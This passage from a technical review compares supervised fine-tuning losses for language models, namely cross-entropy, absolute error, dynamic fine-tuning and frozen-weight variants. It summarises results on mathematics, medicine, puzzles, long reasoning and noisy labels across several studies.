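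Li and colleagues order these tasks by the mean probability a model gives the training tokens before fine-tuning. The mean was 0.76 to 0.81 for mathematics and 0.50 to 0.59 for medicine. For the puzzles, it was 0.01 with three models and 0.07 with Qwen2.5-7B. They call this ordering the model-capability continuum and suggest measuring the mean before choosing a loss.

The failure on puzzles looks like the underfitting that absolute error shows on CIFAR-100, where examples also start at a very low p. Minimising absolute error maximises the mean probability of the training tokens, yet on the puzzles cross-entropy ended with a higher mean. In mathematics, where the token weights start out larger, absolute error ended with the higher mean.

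Varying the exponent a produced the same pattern. Accuracy in mathematics rose until a was about 1 and then stayed level up to 10. On the puzzles, the best value was 0.1, the smallest tested, and performance fell quickly as a approached 1.

### Stronger and weaker models on the same task

Mathematics and figfont puzzles differ in more than their starting probability, so Li and colleagues also varied model size within one task. They fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on about 140,000 general instructions and had an automatic judge compare the answers. After a correction for answer length, models trained with absolute error won 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion.

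This trend supports the continuum, but the learning rate also fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the smallest model to 10⁻⁶ for the largest. Ou and Zhang found that the learning rate alone can change how robust a loss is, so model size may not explain the whole trend. In mathematics, the advantage of absolute error also grew as models increased from 3 to 32 billion parameters, but the two largest again used lower learning rates.

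In a further test on coding problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model pretrained on program code, averaged 77.8% with absolute error and 74.7% with cross-entropy. In another test, on seven languages with little training text, including Wolof and Zulu, cross-entropy did better, with 16.1% against 11.5% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 16.2% against 13.3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Which tokens do the damage

To find out which tokens matter, Li and colleagues ranked the mathematics tokens by the probability Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave them before fine-tuning, then trained on selected parts of the ranking. They used cross-entropy, absolute error and log(1 − p), a loss whose weight is p.

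With all three losses, training on only the most likely tenth of tokens gave the best results, and training on only the least likely tokens gave poor ones. When training with cross-entropy used all the tokens, the least likely tenth caused most of the harm.

That last result is surprising, because about 81% of the tokens started above p = 0.55. The top tenth must therefore be tokens the model already predicted with near certainty, and these can hardly have taught it new mathematics. Fine-tuning probably helped by drawing out abilities the model already had, and training on the unlikely tokens interfered with this.

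### A theorem about the first training step

Li and colleagues also proved a theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It compares how fast two losses raise the probability of the correct token at the first instant of training. Under its conditions, absolute error is faster if the model is strong and cross-entropy is faster if the model is weak. The main assumptions are these:

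- Each context has exactly one correct next token.
- The network can change all logits equally easily and independently of each other.
- A weak model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.
- For a strong model, the correct token and the training label have a combined probability of at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases.
- For a strong model, the share of wrong labels is above a certain threshold.

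An example shows why the last condition is needed. Let c be the probability of the correct token, p that of the label, and S the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. Let s be 1 for cross-entropy and p for absolute error. The correct token's probability then changes at the rate

- sc(1 − 2c + S) if the label is correct, so that p = c;
- −sc(c + p − S) if the label is another token.

Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.8, one wrong token has 0.05, and the rest is spread thinly over other tokens. Training on a correct label raises the 0.8 at a rate of 0.034 under cross-entropy and 0.027 under absolute error. If the label is the wrong token, training lowers the 0.8 at a rate of 0.166 under cross-entropy but only 0.008 under absolute error. In this example, absolute error therefore raises the correct token's probability faster on average once more than about 4% of the labels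 are wrong. With no wrong labels, cross-entropy would be better for the strong model too.

The theorem therefore assumes that the data contain wrong labels and cannot show that they do. It allows only one correct token per context, so an acceptable synonym also counts as wrong. It also covers only the first instant and does not describe what happens as p changes.

### The same loss from reinforcement learning

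Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at absolute error by another route. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Models trained this way often do better on new problems than models trained on demonstrations, and Wu and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradient. Their argument has four steps:

1. The policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning, averages reward × ∇log π(y) over answers y that the model generates with probability π(y).
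2. The cross-entropy gradient for a demonstrated answer can take the same form. The reward is 1 if y matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise, and an extra factor of 1/π(y) appears.
3. This factor is very large for unlikely answers, which they blame for unstable training and poor generalisation.
4. Multiplying the loss by π cancels the factor. They do this for each token separately and call the method dynamic fine-tuning.

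The resulting loss is −p log p, with the first p treated as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient is therefore −p∇log p, which equals −∇p, the gradient of absolute error. If the first p were not held constant, the loss would be Blurry Loss with g = 1, which pushes the model away from any label with p below 0.37.

The third step has the same problem as reading cross-entropy's gradient as −1/p. The factor 1/π(y) is large only for answers that the model rarely generates, and it cancels with the probability π(y) of generating them. *InfoSFT* (2026) shows that cross-entropy multiplies the gradient of every demonstrated answer's log-likelihood by 1, whereas dynamic fine-tuning multiplies it by the answer's probability. At the logits, no token's weight under cross-entropy exceeds 1. The derivation leads to a useful loss, but exploding gradients do not explain why that loss helps.

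The results closely match those of Li and colleagues, who largely followed the same setup. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.92% before training. After training on 100,000 NuminaMath examples, it averaged 18.01% with cross-entropy and 31.58% with dynamic fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues found an exception on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. Accuracy was 31.24% before training, 36.62% after training with cross-entropy and 30.14% after dynamic fine-tuning. They conclude that dynamic fine-tuning reinforces a model's existing predictions, which does not help it to learn new facts.

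### More certain but less varied answers

Training with absolute error raises the probability of the most common label until it reaches 1, which helped in the image experiments but can be a drawback for text. If 60% of authors continue a sentence with "so" and 40% with "hence", cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "so" a probability of 0.6, whereas absolute error raises that probability until the model never writes "hence". *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses the limit of dynamic fine-tuning and also finds that nearly all the probability ends up on the top-ranked token.

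In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions with dynamic fine-tuning. They sorted held-out tokens into five groups by their initial probability under the model. During training, probabilities in the most likely groups quickly rose to nearly 1, while those in the least likely group fell towards zero. Absolute error widens early differences in probability in the same way, which lets image classifiers unlearn wrong labels.

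Their remedy is to take the weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model. If p₀ is a token's probability before fine-tuning, the loss is −p₀ log p and the weight is p₀(1 − p). A token therefore gains weight if its probability falls during training, as under cross-entropy. In the example above, if the pretrained model gave "so" and "hence" equal probability, the pulls would again cancel at 0.6.

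The next table compares models trained on NuminaMath with different loss functions. It shows, in per cent, the average accuracy over 16 sampled answers per problem and the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 16.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, any of 16 | Qwen3-8B-Base, average | Qwen3-8B-Base, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.95 | 64.12 | 29.87 | 66.40 |
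| Cross-entropy | 23.54 | 55.52 | 23.22 | 55.03 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 35.89 | 53.86 | 36.36 | 57.41 |
| Frozen weights | 39.65 | 68.62 | 36.65 | 63.77 |

Average accuracy again rose sharply in these results, but both models solved fewer problems in 16 attempts after dynamic fine-tuning than before any fine-tuning. Part of the gain probably comes from sharper predictions. All three groups sampled mathematics answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a model that puts more probability on its most likely answer will score higher on average without being able to solve anything new. Frozen weights preserved more variety in the answers, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B they improved both measures.

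The lost variety may matter if training continues with reinforcement learning. When Wang, Salzmann and colleagues added this stage, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 42.7% from a cross-entropy start and 39.6% from a dynamic fine-tuning start, reversing dynamic fine-tuning's earlier lead. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, dynamic fine-tuning stayed ahead, with 35.2% against 32.2%. Their coding results also differ from the favourable ones above. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned, fell from 51.8% to 43.9% with cross-entropy and to 42.2% with dynamic fine-tuning.

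### Longer reasoning reverses the result

The largest gains from absolute error all come from NuminaMath, whose solutions are short. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, compared the losses on three kinds of demonstration. The short ones, averaging 426 tokens, came from NuminaMath. Another language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the medium ones (1,337 tokens) and the long ones (9,062 tokens), the latter in a mode where it explores and checks ideas before answering. The table gives average mathematics accuracy in per cent, with cross-entropy before the slash and absolute error after it.

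| Model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.1 | 45.6 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3 / 43.0 | 47.5 / 48.4 | 56.1 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 39.6 | 46.4 / 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3 / 21.8 | 29.2 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 23.3 |

Absolute error beat cross-entropy by 8 to 15 points on short demonstrations and by about one point or less on medium ones, but did worse by 5 to 29 points on long ones. The choice of demonstrations also made more difference than the choice of loss, since every model did better with cross-entropy on medium demonstrations than with absolute error on short ones. Length may not be the only cause of these differences, because the short demonstrations came from a different source and the models trained on them for one epoch instead of three.

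Yu, Liang and colleagues attribute the reversal to words that connect the steps of long reasoning, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". These words appear often in the long demonstrations, where the reasoning drops one idea and tries another. A base model rarely assigns them high probability, so absolute error gives them little weight and the model does not learn them properly. As evidence, they report that Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 29,000 tokens per answer after training with absolute error, compared with 14,000 with cross-entropy, as if it had not learned when to stop. Llama behaved similarly. But the two Qwen3 models wrote shorter answers with absolute error than with cross-entropy, so a failure to stop cannot explain their lower accuracy.

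The mean starting probability can be a poor guide for choosing a loss. A long demonstration could have a high mean because most of its tokens are routine, even though the few tokens that direct the reasoning are unlikely. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar limit in a controlled synthetic task, where dynamic fine-tuning beat cross-entropy when the training data were too hard for the small number of examples, but could not fit highly complex data well.

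### Are low-probability tokens noise?

Li and colleagues conclude that low-probability tokens "act primarily as noise" to a strong model. Their experiments show that training on these tokens makes such a model worse at mathematics. This does not mean that the tokens are wrong, and several results suggest that most are not.

Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probability after dynamic fine-tuning were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. These tokens are arbitrary choices of style rather than errors, but training a model to copy them may still do harm, because most of the gradient then goes towards matching one author's phrasing.

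Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, tested how well a low probability identifies noise. They inserted an irrelevant sentence, for example about exercise, into the middle of a tenth of 1,000 NuminaMath solutions. The 10% of tokens with the lowest probability contained 39.65% of the inserted tokens, about four times as many as a random 10% would. But only 3.25% of the tokens in that group were inserted. The original solutions may also contain errors, so the true share of noise could be higher. Still, a low-probability token is more likely than average to be noise but probably isn't, because so few tokens are noise (about 0.8% of all tokens were inserted). Most of the inserted tokens were outside the low-probability group, probably because the later words of an irrelevant sentence are easy to predict from its first few.

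If absolute error worked by ignoring mistakes, its advantage over cross-entropy should grow with the number of mistakes. Yu, Liang and colleagues generated 48,000 medium-length solutions, separated those with correct final answers from those with wrong ones, and trained four models on each set. Models trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct answers. Averaged over the four models, absolute error beat cross-entropy by nearly the same margin on both sets, 1.6 points on the correct solutions and 1.8 points on the wrong ones. The test is mild, because a single slip can lead a solution to a wrong answer. In one of their examples, the model starts a product at the wrong index and then applies the right method.

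Absolute error protects a language model when many labels are wrong. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with the original labels and with some of them corrupted. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean, cross-entropy | Clean, absolute error | Corrupted, cross-entropy | Corrupted, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
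| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.2 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 27.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.0 | 91.0 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 85.0 |

With four options, 27% is close to guessing. Li and colleagues describe the corruption as small, but in the image experiments cross-entropy did much better than chance even with 40% of labels wrong, so the size of the gap may depend on how they chose the wrong answers. With clean labels, cross-entropy was better, even though both models already answered over 80% of the questions correctly. Li and colleagues place the clean version at the weak end of their continuum and the corrupted version at the strong end, although the models and questions are the same. Label quality therefore matters as well as the model's capability.

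Unlikely tokens can also be the most useful ones. In their medical experiment, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues used the pretrained model to split the training tokens into a more likely and a less likely half. Training on only the less likely half gave 35.7% accuracy on medical questions, better than training on all tokens with cross-entropy (33.4%). Training on only the more likely half gave 30.6%, slightly below the untrained model (31.4%). Li and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. A model that lacks medical facts has to learn them from tokens it does not expect. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly objects that dynamic fine-tuning suppresses unlikely tokens whether they are stylistic noise or dense biomedical content.

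*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) frames the problem as how far to trust each label. It shows that the gradient of any loss on a single token is the same as that of cross-entropy towards some target distribution. For absolute error, this target gives the label a share p, the probability the model already assigns to it, and distributes the remaining 1 − p according to the model's own predictions. A label at p = 0.8 therefore has a total target probability of 0.96, and one at p = 0.05 has only about 0.10. Because this share depends only on the model's current prediction, absolute error treats a doubtful label and a gap in the model's knowledge alike. Xie and colleagues instead fill the remaining share with a mixture of the model's predictions and those of a teacher model, which can supply the missing knowledge. Their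 method did best overall across ten combinations of model and dataset.

Other methods use more of the model's predictions than the probability of the labelled token. Yu, Wei and colleagues compare a token's rank with the rank expected given the model's uncertainty. An unlikely token matters less where many words would fit, as with "essentially", than where the model gave a high probability to a different number. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) uses the gap between the labelled token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens, and concentrates training on tokens where this gap is moderate.

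A second method from Wang, Salzmann and colleagues adds a token's probability to those of all the other tokens that the pretrained model ranks no higher, and keeps the token if the total is at least 0.5. It therefore always keeps the model's first choice, even if that token's probability is only 0.2, but drops a token with probability 0.2 if the model gave 0.8 to another. In mathematics, the method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 40.67%, one point more than frozen weights alone. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the gain was 2.6 points.
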